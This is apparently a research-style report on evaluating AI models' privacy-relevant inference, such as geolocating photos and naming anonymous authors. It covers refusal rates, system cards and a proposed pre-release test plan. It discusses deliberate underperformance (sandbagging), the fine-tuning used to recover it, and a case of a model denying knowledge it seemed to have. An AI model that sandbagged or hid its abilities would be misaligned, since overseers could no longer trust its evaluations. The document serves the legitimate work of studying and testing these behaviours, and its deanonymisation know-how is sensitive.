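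A tester can also be selective within a single trial. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, which includes misses as well as hits, reports that a model identified a bad photo of Mount Olympus on its third guess. Willison's photo took two guesses. Either result could count as a success or a failure depending on how many guesses are allowed, so a tester should set that number before the trial and report every attempt.

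### Refusals and denials

The tool through which a tester reaches a model can change its score as much as the choice of model. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments through Claude Code and through the API. They used a short prompt that simply asked for the username, and their full prompt, which asks for observations, reasoning and a best guess. In Claude Code, they had replaced the system prompt, disabled all tools and removed the account's email address. The numbers of comments were:

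| Access and prompt | Gave a name | Right name | Refused | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, short prompt | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 |
| Claude Code, full prompt | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 |
| API, short prompt | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 |
| API, full prompt | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 |

The same model named the right user for 4% of the comments in the first row and 36% in the last. The sample contains more familiar writers than a random sample would. Most refusals cited the harm of accusing the wrong person. A developer that relied on refusal rates might find the first row reassuring, but anyone with API access could get the results in the last row.

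The table also helps separate hidden ability from ignorance. With the short prompt, moving from Claude Code to the API produced 262 more names and 135 more right answers. About half of the extra names were right, so the refusals in Claude Code had hidden a lot of knowledge. Switching to the full prompt on the API produced another 184 names but only 24 more right answers, so most of the "could not tell" replies that disappeared were probably accurate.

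Models can also write that they lack an ability they have. In Willison's test, o3 began by writing that it couldn't see images and would have to rely on the file's metadata, then described the house and the flowers. Stevens found that Opus 4.7 sometimes needed encouragement because it "really strongly believes that it's incapable" of identifying an author. In either case, a tester who accepted the first reply would have recorded that the model lacked the ability, when a second message could have shown otherwise.

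### Effort, tools and prompts

Low reasoning effort mainly hides knowledge that a model can only partly recall. On comments by Reddit users about whom Opus 5.5 had slight knowledge, a tester who used the low setting to save money would have missed about two-thirds of the correct answers the model gave at maximum effort.

Missing tools can also hide an ability. Willison suspects that enlarging a number plate helped o3, though he doubts that it needed 25 separate crops. The Claude models he tried at the time couldn't zoom in like this. A model without a zoom tool may score low more because it couldn't make out details in the image than because it lacked knowledge.

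The prompt can change a model's score even when the model answers every question. In another task, Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in a text. For texts in which an AI had put a person's ideas into words, asking for observations before the verdict raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The GeoTrace procedure more than doubled GPT-5-mini's street-level accuracy in locating photos.

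### The case of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 about six weeks after Opus 4.7, the model that had passed Kelsey Piper's test. Stevens repeated his own test with prompts as close as possible to the ones that had worked before. Opus 4.8 refused much more often than 4.7, and when it did guess, it never named him. By his paraphrase, it replied that it could not do the task, that it would not pretend otherwise, and that claims about earlier Claude models were self-deception or manipulation.

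Other testers had mixed results. Claude models had recognised one writer since Opus 4.5, but the writer needed four rounds of persuasion to get Opus 4.8 to guess, and its first twenty names didn't include the right one. Opus 4.7 succeeded with the same prompt at the same effort setting. But Opus 4.8 had recognised this writer before, from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it had not lost the ability completely.

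One explanation is that Anthropic trained the model not to unmask people. The model would then still have the knowledge, and some users saw hints of it when Claude listed people close to the right one in its reasoning, then replied that it had no idea. However, training a model to refuse would not by itself explain Stevens's wrong names, because the training would also have to affect the model's guesses.

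A second possibility is that the refusals are a side effect of training for honesty. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, thezvi sees attempts to correct Opus 4.7's problems with honesty and sycophancy, and argues that such changes also affect other behaviour. A model that has learned not to make claims it can't support might stop naming authors on a hunch. This explanation fits the wording of the refusals, but such training should lead to fewer and better guesses, and Stevens got only wrong ones. However, a model that gives in after repeated refusals may guess carelessly.

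Opus 4.8 might also have become worse in general, but this is unlikely. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports improvements over 4.7 across benchmarks, and the review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the new model "once again smarter". It may still have lost some particular skills. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that it did much worse than 4.7 on Vending Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business.

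Finally, Stevens may have been unlucky. His success rate with Opus 4.7 had been about 90% on one day and 15% on another. If the true rate for 4.8 were 15%, ten attempts would all fail about 20% of the time, and twenty attempts about 4% of the time. Even three failures in a row would be very rare at a rate of 90%. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so chance could still explain the failures, especially as he couldn't use exactly the same prompts.

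Honesty training seems to explain the reported refusals best, but they come from a handful of self-selected testers, so settling the question would take better tests. To check whether the difference between the models is due to chance, a tester would give both the same texts and prompts in random order, with the number of attempts fixed beforehand. To check for a general decline, the tester would add tasks unrelated to identifying people, where such a decline should also appear.

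Anthropic could test whether later training caused the change by comparing the finished model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The tester would give the base model an unsigned post followed by "Posted by" and record the probability of each name. If the base model recognised the writer and the finished model didn't, later training would be responsible. Outsiders can run this comparison only if a developer publishes both versions. The one open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested was bad at naming authors.

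This comparison wouldn't separate deliberate suppression from honesty training, since both happen after the base model is complete. A further test could use unsigned passages by long-dead novelists. Training to protect privacy should leave a model willing to name the novelists, whereas general caution about unsupported claims should make it guess less often here too.

Near misses can reveal suppressed knowledge, but they also need a control. If a text discusses AI safety, a model may list AI safety researchers without recognising anything about the writer. A tester should ask for 20 ranked names and compare them with the names the model gives for other people's texts on the same subject. If the model recognises the writer, the writer's name or those of close associates should appear more often for the writer's own text.

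Whatever happened to Opus 4.8 didn't last in the Claude series, since Opus 5.5 later named the right reviewer for almost half of the ICML reviews.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. The reports about Opus 4.8 contain no good evidence of this, since refusing openly is different from giving wrong answers on purpose. But sandbagging would defeat most of the controls described so far, because a better prompt or a higher effort setting doesn't help if the model is trying to fail.

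To study the problem, researchers build models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Because they know the ability is there, they can check whether a method recovers it. The standard method is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on correct answers. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a few correct examples are enough to recover the hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that a newer method closes 94–101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance in eleven such models, about as much as fine-tuning does.

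Both methods are mainly useful to developers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its technique requires access to the model's weights, and that fine-tuning already works in that setting. The experiments also use models that researchers built to underperform. A model that learned to underperform in some other way might be harder to unlock, so an unchanged score after fine-tuning would not prove that the model has no hidden ability.

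Fine-tuning might raise a score by teaching the ability instead of revealing it. For author identification, the tester can check for this by fine-tuning the model on texts by one group of writers and testing it on texts by a separate group. The fine-tuning texts contain nothing about how the second group writes, so if the model names those writers correctly, it must have learned how they write before fine-tuning.

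### Errors and controls

Each row lists an error, whether it raises or lowers the score, a sign that it may have occurred, and a way to prevent or measure it.

| Error | Direction | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location data in the file | Up | The guess follows planted coordinates | Use screenshots; plant false coordinates |
| Account memory, location or custom instructions | Up | The answer changes with a different account | Use an API; use photos from far away; send the prompt without the text |
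| Test items in the training data | Up | Scores fall on new items | Use unpublished items or ones newer than the model's release |
| Photographers shared with the reference data | Up | Scores fall when photographers are separated | Separate them and compare with random removal |
| Search finds the original page | Up | A query repeats the text, or the answer cites the page | Report scores with and without search |
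| Selective reporting | Up | Nobody knows how many attempts failed | Fix the items, attempts and scoring in advance; report everything |
| Refusal | Down | The refusal rate depends on the prompt or access route | Ask for a best guess; count refusals separately |
| Denial of the ability | Down | The model succeeds after encouragement | Repeat the request; check for near misses against a control |
| Low reasoning effort | Down | Scores rise at higher settings | Test at maximum effort |
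| Missing tools or a weak prompt | Down | Scores rise with zoom, search or a structured prompt | Try several prompts and sets of tools |
| Deliberate underperformance | Down | Scores jump after a few training examples | Fine-tune on correct answers; test on unrelated items |

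## What developers tested, and why they expected less

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran beforehand. The cards show which abilities each company tested for and how thoroughly. OpenAI tested geolocation in 2023. In its o3 card and in Anthropic's 2026 cards, the tests most related to inference ability mostly measure whether a model declines a request.

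### GPT-4V and the city limit

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists geolocation among its privacy tests, alongside naming people in photos. OpenAI used two public datasets, one of GeoGuessr images and one built for matching different views of the same place. It measured "broad geolocation", such as naming the city. The card contains no geolocation score, but OpenAI wrote that the model's abilities "generally do not go deeper than the level of identifying a city". It concluded that someone would be less likely to find a person's precise location "via the model alone".

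OpenAI's statement is more careful than the dismissal the researcher Ritter remembers. In the same passage of the card, OpenAI warned that geolocation could expose people who want to keep their location private. But the statement is too vague to test. It would arguably be true even of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which misses the right street in most cases. Yet Mythos Preview finds the street for almost a quarter of Flickr photos, which is a serious threat to privacy.

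OpenAI's geolocation test could hardly have revealed that a model can locate a photo more precisely than the test requires. If the correct answer is a city, a model that can also identify the street gets the same score as one that can't. Suppose two models each name the right city for 60 of 100 photos, and one of them could also name the street for 30. Both score 60%. In its general description of its accuracy tests, OpenAI says the model chooses between five options. If the geolocation test used that format, the model had no opportunity to name a street.

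The choice of pictures probably lowered expectations too, because neither dataset consists of personal photos. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, GPT-4.1, a later model, did far better on photos resembling social media posts than on generic street views. If GPT-4V had a similar gap, testing it on street views would have made it look much less precise than it was on the photos people share.

In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), Ethan Mendes and colleagues studied GPT-4V on photos of that kind. Annotators held 1,000 conversations with the model about where images were taken, and the researchers recorded how precise a location the model had revealed at each turn. The most precise levels included the names of restaurants and buildings. Grainge and colleagues later reused the images under the name GPTGeoChat. Mendes and colleagues found it "somewhat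 surprising" that current models were such capable geolocators, and called the privacy risk immediate.

Their conversations show that GPT-4V could identify locations more precisely than the city, but they don't refute "in most cases", because most of the images contain text and they weren't a random sample of the photos people post. In a conversation, the user can also ask "which street?" after the model names the city. A test that asks once and grades the city can miss the model's ability to give that more precise answer.

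OpenAI had some evidence of what users would ask, because more than a thousand people tried GPT-4V over three months before its release. In a sample of their prompts, 20% asked for a general explanation or description of an image, and OpenAI gives "where" questions as one example. OpenAI analysed this traffic to learn about identifying people, medical advice and solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), but not about geolocation.

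### The skill that users found within a day

OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Its first paragraph describes models that can crop and transform images, search the web and run code while they reason. By the following afternoon, BGR (2025) had reported a viral trend of people asking the new models where photos were taken. The same day, business professor Ethan Mollick posted a test, quoted by The Statesman, in which he removed a photo's location data and told o3 to "geoguess this".

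None of the card's image tests measures geolocation. The two most related to inference ability measure how often a model refuses to identify a person in a photo or to draw an "ungrounded inference". The adversarial prompts are designed to bypass these refusals.

| Share of requests refused | Prompts | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
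| Identifying a person | Adversarial | 77% | 95% | 88% |
| Ungrounded inference | Ordinary | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference | Adversarial | 82% | 92% | 81% |

When o3 didn't refuse an adversarial request to identify someone, it may have given the right name, a wrong name or a vague description. All three count the same, so even these failures provide little evidence of how well o3 can identify people.

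When the news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI about the trend, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information, has safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitors for abuse, according to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*. The card reported tests of roughly these protections, which don't obviously apply to someone who uploads a stranger's holiday photo and asks only where it was taken.

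Some of the excitement was overdone. When heise online tried o4-mini, the model recognised a striking mountain lake at once but gave slightly wrong coordinates. Shown an ordinary German residential street without signs, it zoomed in on details for about a minute and a half and then chose the wrong place.

The ability wasn't new either. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports TechCrunch's finding that GPT-4o, released without the new image reasoning, gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". Jay and colleagues had published their results for o1 two months earlier. So in April 2025, public awareness of the ability grew more than the ability itself. Anyone at OpenAI who followed the research had reason to test for it.

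It is less clear whether OpenAI had noticed the skill in o3. heise online found no explicit mention of finding locations in OpenAI's announcement of the image features. However, Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* reports that an example in OpenAI's announcement seems to have started the craze. Both reports could be right if the example involved recognising a place but the text described only image reasoning in general. In that case, OpenAI had seen the skill and didn't think it needed a safety test.

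### Correct deductions fall outside the category

OpenAI defines an ungrounded inference as one that the information in the image or text does not justify. Its examples include questions about which person in a photo is more dangerous, or what job a woman has. The definition is almost the same as in the GPT-4V card. OpenAI wants to stop models from repeating stereotypes and making false claims about people. The guesses about gender and race in *DAIQ* showed that this is a real problem.

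But if a model correctly deduces something from good evidence, the inference is grounded. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a woman at a kitchen table and asks what she does for a living. If the photo shows only the woman and the table, any answer is ungrounded and the model should decline. If it also shows a ward rota on the fridge and a hospital lanyard on the chair, "nurse" is a well-supported answer. The second photo reveals more about her, but the answer doesn't count as an ungrounded inference. A model that gets better at noticing such details will make more deductions of this kind, and a test of ungrounded inference won't measure the improvement.

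In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4V refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inference. But when Tömekçe and colleagues used a different kind of prompt, the same model readily inferred Reddit users' traits from their photos, and was usually right. The two results are compatible because the requests refused in OpenAI's tests were about people in images, and most of the Reddit photos showed no people.

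The card's other safety scores have a similar limit. For disallowed content, OpenAI measures the share of answers that do not violate its policies, and separately checks that models comply with harmless requests. The question "Where was this taken?" usually looks harmless, and a correct answer does not violate the policies, however precise it is, so the safety test does not flag it.

### Conduct and ability in the Claude cards

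Anthropic's tests of "tracking and surveillance" come closer to the subject. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays this user over several turns, and a grader judges whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic substantially revised these scenarios for Sonnet 5.

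In one test, Sonnet 5 built a scheme for profiling people but declined to apply it to social media posts, as Anthropic wanted. The test therefore didn't show whether the profiles would have been accurate. Staab and colleagues measured that kind of accuracy on Reddit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the new model behaved worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance when testers used the API without a system prompt. The new model may therefore be more willing to help someone follow another person, but this result doesn't show whether it would find that person more often. A new set of tests on influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each, includes requests to profile dissidents and activists, but it also scores conduct rather than ability.

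The tables of contents of these two cards and of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview have no headings for geolocation, attribute inference or naming human authors. The closest sections cover how Mythos Preview recognises user messages written by a model and, in the Fable 5.1 card, self-recognition bias. The image tests for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 cover charts, documents, technical drawings and using a computer screen. These documents are long enough that a short test could appear under another heading, so the missing headings show only that the abilities were not prominent in the cards.

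The position for Fable 5.2 is similar but less certain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better vision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card under 37 headings, none of which concerns these abilities. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card, so he might have skipped a routine test. In any case, the evidence that Fable 5.2 can name peer reviewers comes from outside researchers.

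Anthropic tested geolocation in a study published in September 2026, which used models including Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 to locate Twitter users and Flickr photos. Those two models' cards date from April and June respectively, and Anthropic may have run some of the tests before releasing the models. Still, a customer reading the headings of the Sonnet 5 card at release would not have found geolocation among them.

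In other fields, the same card reports ability separately from willingness. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks in reproducing known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded 52.7% of the time with its safeguards off and never with the default safeguards on. For biological weapons, Anthropic also tested a version of the model without harmlessness safeguards and reported the highest score from several training snapshots, to estimate the most the model could do. For tracking and surveillance, the card describes how the model behaved but gives no measure of ability comparable to the 52.7%.

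### By-products and lists of dangers

One possible reason developers measured so little, or expected less than users found, is that nobody set out to build these abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-4V on a large mix of text and images, and the model learned road signs and shop names along with everything else. Until somebody thinks to look for it, such a by-product may lack the team, target and test that a planned feature has.

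This explains how an ability can go unnoticed, but developers do test many abilities that arise as by-products of training, such as arithmetic in GPT-3. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4V could solve CAPTCHAs, though there is no sign that it had trained the model to do so. OpenAI had evidently thought about bots getting past website security.

Each company's list of serious dangers helps determine what its testers think about. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first models released under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. That version tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's equivalent policy covers chemical and biological weapons, models acting against human intentions, and automated research. Locating a person from a photo can get that person killed, but it doesn't threaten thousands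 of people at once, so it was reasonable to put most of the testing effort elsewhere.

The lists seem to be the best explanation for the missing scores. The Sonnet 5 card reports full measurements of ability for the fields with dedicated risk assessments, but only a conduct score for surveillance. OpenAI's two cards also fit this explanation. GPT-4V had a crude geolocation test, while o3, which was more capable, had none among its image tests. The lists can't explain a low expectation, such as OpenAI's view of GPT-4V, because a company can leave a skill off its list without predicting that the skill is weak.

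The o3 card includes one case in which a model beat a stated expectation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had used earlier trends to project the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, which exceeded the projection. METR could detect this because it had a projection to compare with, but the card has no similar projection for working out where photos were taken.

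### Tools that arrive after the test

OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4V applied to "the model alone". It could have been right in September 2023 but become misleading once someone connected the model to a search engine or a tool for enlarging signs. Mollick, quoted by The Statesman, attributed o3's results to smart guessing combined with zooming, web search and reading text.

The measurements only partly support this. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini found the right street much more often with web search and the GeoTrace procedure. But search didn't help on street panoramas with few readable clues, and TechCrunch's comparison with GPT-4o suggests older models managed to locate photos without zooming. Tools probably account for a good part of the models' precision on photos with signs, but much less of their ability to recognise a region.

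The timing fits GPT-4V but not o3. OpenAI described o3's image tools and web search at the start of the card, so they can't have surprised the company after release. Tools don't explain author identification either, because Desai and colleagues got their results without any.

### Refusals

OpenAI knew that GPT-4V could recognise some faces and trained it not to answer. It had tested the model on celebrities, politicians and its own employees, and an appendix charts how well the model could tell people apart. OpenAI writes that it could "steer" GPT-4V to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people and steer its accuracy to 0%. A reader who sees only the 0% might conclude that the model can't recognise faces, and a developer could make the same mistake about any task a model declines.

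Refusals can explain very little for locations, because ChatGPT answered questions about them freely in April 2025. They matter more for authorship, where Fable 5.2's score depended heavily on the access route and the prompt. But there is no public evidence that refusals misled Anthropic. The company also hadn't published a forecast that its models would fail to recognise writers, so it may not have been surprised by Piper's discovery, even though users were.

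### Clues that testers don't notice

Before releasing o3, OpenAI hired outside testers to look for unsafe answers about images. The testers saw anonymous replies from several models side by side and had to create conversations in which at least one reply seemed unsafe. OpenAI then scored the models by which replies the testers judged least safe. This method works well for hazards a tester can imagine, but someone who sees only a fence and a strip of grass in a photo has little reason to ask a model for the address.

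Wang and Feamster found that people are poor judges of what a text gives away, and most safety testers would overlook the small roadside details that the expert players in GeoRC used. Anthropic's surveillance scenarios also start from what policy experts think a malicious user would try. Tests written by hand could therefore plausibly miss an ability because the people writing them didn't anticipate it.

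Not knowing which clues a model will use is a poor reason for missing its ability to geolocate photos. A tester who has photos with known coordinates can measure how far each guess is from the truth. Testers can check authorship identification in the same way, using unsigned texts whose authors they know. Inference of personal traits is harder to test, because human labellers can miss the clues the model uses.

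### Facts that survive deletion

Developers might also have expected that removing personal facts from the training data would stop a model from stating them. OpenAI reports using "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" in the data for o3. Such a filter can delete a sentence that gives someone's home town, but it's much less likely to delete the same person's complaints about a closed swimming pool and a late bus, which could help a model deduce the town.

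In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can put such fragments together. They fine-tuned a model on statements giving the distances between known cities and an unnamed city, identified only by a code. When they asked the model about the code, without including the distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning, it could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it.

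A place 344 km from London lies on a circle around London, and if it is also 1,053 km from Madrid, it lies on a second circle around Madrid. The circles cross at two points, Paris and a spot in the English Channel, so two distances are enough to identify the city. The model seems to have done something equivalent during training, from separate examples, and could then state the result in words.

Treutlein and colleagues found the same effect in other tasks. A model trained on the results of individual coin flips could report that the coin was biased, and one trained only on input-output pairs could write down the function linking them. But the effect was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

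In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans later found a sharper limit. They taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts had appeared in separate documents, models could combine them by writing out the steps but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Current models usually reason before answering, so this limit offers little protection in practice.

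These experiments are a good reason not to rely on filtering, but weak evidence about why developers underestimated their models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that filtering stops a model from making deductions, and OpenAI says only that it reduces personal information. Most of the deductions researchers have measured also start from clues in the user's photo or text, which a filter on the training data can't remove. In the closest real case, the ICML reviews, nothing public had connected the reviews with their authors, so a filter had no link to delete. Fable 5.2 still matched more than half of them to their authors.

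### What developers may have known

Developers may have known about some of these abilities but not thought them very dangerous. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that good geolocation demonstrates world knowledge and helps users who are searching for "an item or place". If OpenAI regarded the skill as an ordinary feature, that would explain why the o3 card has no geolocation score.

Other tools could already geolocate some photos. Google Lens beat most of the chatbots in Bellingcat's June 2025 trial. When discussing cyberattacks, Anthropic says it scales its safeguards to the help a model gives beyond "other widely used models and tools". By that standard, a chatbot that recognises a famous bridge adds almost nothing, and a developer in early 2025 could have reasonably concluded that geolocation was a small additional risk.

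The argument gets weaker as the models improve. Lens searches for similar pictures, so it's most useful when somebody has already photographed the same place, whereas a model can infer the location from details such as a bus stop and a type of kerb. PIGEON's developers thought the risk serious enough to withhold their model in 2024. For unsigned texts, there was no popular tool to compare the models with.

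Among these cases, only OpenAI's statement about GPT-4V gives a published expectation, and later evidence suggests that it was too low. The cards for o3 and the Claude models show that certain measurements were missing or hard to find, but not whether the developers would have been surprised by the results. Internal forecasts or test results from before each release could settle that, but neither company has published any for these abilities. When Opus 4.8 began refusing to name writers, weeks after users had publicised what Opus 4.7 could do, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had intended the change.

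## How to look for unexpected deductions before release

Testers are more likely to find deductions nobody predicted if they start from the material users will give a model rather than from a list of known dangers. The test programme described here has seven steps. Researchers have tried parts of most of them, though often to test other abilities.

| Step | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|
| List the inputs and the facts each might reveal | Proposal, though researchers have tested several of the entries |
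| Search for abilities missing from the list | Tried on other kinds of task |
| Write down forecasts, then score the surprise | Tried for biology and AI benchmarks |
| Test with refusals reduced, tools on and high effort | Tried, mostly for cyber and weapons risks |
| Report results by subgroup | Tried by outside researchers |
| Compare with experts, ordinary people and existing tools | Tried in part |
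| Repeat when the model or its tools change | Proposal for deductions |

### Listing what each input could reveal

Testers write down every kind of input the model accepts, the facts it might reveal, and a way to know the right answer. A list might begin like this:

| Input | Facts it might reveal | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a street | Place, date, time of day | The camera's own record |
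| Photo of a room | Home town, income, religion, illness | A questionnaire for the occupant |
| Unsigned text | Author, age, first language | The person who wrote it |
| Voice recording | Age, region, health | A questionnaire for the speaker |
| Posts from two accounts | Whether one person owns both | Volunteers who own both |
| Shopping receipts | Household size, pregnancy, diet | A questionnaire for the shopper |

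The right answers should be more precise than anyone expects the model's guesses to be, so that the test doesn't stop at the city level, as OpenAI's test of GPT-4V did. A first test with 300 street photos would cost less than $60 at the price of the GeoTrace procedure.

### Searching beyond the list

A list of risks contains only those its writers thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on how they look for unknown risks, and gives one policy 7% on that criterion. That policy describes testers looking for "speculative risks", but only within categories chosen beforehand, such as harmful or biased outputs.

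In open-ended red teaming, testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms. To look for deductions, they could bring their own unpublished photos, drafts and messages, ask what the model can tell about the people behind them, and follow up on any answer that seems too accurate. Some sessions should use the base model, because a finished assistant may have learned to avoid speculation. A striking guess doesn't prove that the model has the ability, so testers then need to run a controlled test on many items.

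Models can propose tests too. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one model acts as a "scientist" that examines another. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new type of task, with instructions and a scoring rule. It discards tasks that are too similar to existing ones. The second model attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records consistent successes and failures.

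With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. Human raters found 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic grading, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was not exhausted. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks, many of them more unusual, which is a good reason to use several different models as the scientist.

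The published method would probably have missed geolocation and author identification. It covered only single exchanges in text, and the categories that Lu and colleagues highlight are puzzles, code, science, creative writing and law. The scientist model also has no record of where a volunteer took an unpublished photo, so it can't mark the answer. A developer could solve this by giving the scientist model volunteers' photos, texts and questionnaires, and having it propose questions whose answers are in the questionnaires. This adaptation is unproven, but it would take little work to try.

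Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend adding a few long, messy, real-world tasks that people study closely. In their own trial, an agent finished its task with only one avoidable human intervention. They think such results can give early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread. An equivalent test of deduction would be a whole investigation, in which an agent gets a volunteer's posts and photos, a web browser and a day to find out as much as it can about the volunteer.

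Professional investigators and expert GeoGuessr players would be well suited to design and judge these tasks because they can often tell a sound deduction from a lucky guess.

Early users' requests, such as the sample OpenAI had for GPT-4V, are another source of ideas. Testers could sort these requests by what a correct answer would reveal, such as a place, a name or an age, so that questions like "Where was this taken?" would stand out.

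### Writing down forecasts first

Before each test, staff write down the score they expect and a range they are 90% sure will contain the actual score. Suppose they expect the model to place 5% of photos within 1 km of their true location, with a range of 2% to 12%, and it places 24%. The result is 19 percentage points higher than expected and far outside the range. A single miss may be bad luck, but if 15 of 40 results fall outside their ranges, when about four should, the developer has good reason to run tests even when staff expect a low score.

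In a 2025 biology trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The control group had internet access only, and the other group could also use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results were in, and reported them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

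Forecasts of AI benchmark results have tended to be too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021, in which forecasters underestimated progress and AI experts underestimated it even more.

Specialists forecast less accurately than generalists in both cases. In the biology survey, the median virologist predicted 40%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%. The groups were small, so this difference is uncertain. Still, a developer would be wise to include forecasters from outside the team that built the model and to record overestimates as well as underestimates.

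Forecasts also need a stable measure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of why the public evidence could not support a forecast. It argues that a forecast date means little unless the target is well defined and the observations are comparable. Bellingcat's 2025 and 2026 trials are not directly comparable, because the photos and the scoring changed. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping one private test set unchanged for comparisons and adding a new set each time to check for memorisation.

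### Predicting an ability from other measurements

Staff can base their forecasts on general ability scores, smaller models or earlier versions of the model in training. These methods have a mixed record.

General ability scores combine results from many benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* used them with the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale. The best models have improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

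Such a scale can predict some skills well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai et al.) found a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models between a general ability index and accuracy at telling whether a person or an AI had produced a text's wording and ideas. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 were almost equally good at that task, and Opus 5.5 named more than twice as many of the ICML reviewers. General ability probably predicts author identification less well because identifying authors depends heavily on whose writing each model has seen.

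Predictions from smaller models often depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used the same common-sense quiz. In one, accuracy improved smoothly as the training loss fell. In the other, which offered fewer answer choices, accuracy rose and fell. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their training data are also the same. That condition is unlikely to hold for author identification, since a new model's training data may include forums that its predecessor's did not.

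Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate when a model without it would succeed. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. A developer could try the same method with geotagged photos, though the published tests used four standard language benchmarks.

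The most precise forecasts use measurements taken during a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points. Each model learned to continue a pattern it had seen earlier in the text, at some point between step 5,650 and step 7,400. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, always formed first. Its appearance predicted when the ability would arrive, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, on 20 new runs with two other set-ups, and the ability arrived within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

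In another test, Howe built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for other reasons, then trained ten models that could not learn the ability. The warning sign still appeared in all ten. Adding a second sign removed these false alarms, but this required knowing how the ability works. To use this method for geolocation or author identification, a developer would first have to discover which component to monitor.

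A simpler option is to run the deduction tests on versions of the model saved during training. Testers should plot the median error or the probability of the right name, not just the share of exactly correct answers.

### Testing at full strength

Testers run each test on a version of the model that refuses less, with search, zoom and code switched on and reasoning effort set to maximum. They then repeat the test on each product as customers will receive it. Comparing the results shows how much of the ability the safeguards block, and whether they block it in every product. Fable 5.2, for instance, refused far more often in Claude Code than through the API. The earlier controls, such as removing location data and using unpublished items, apply to every run.

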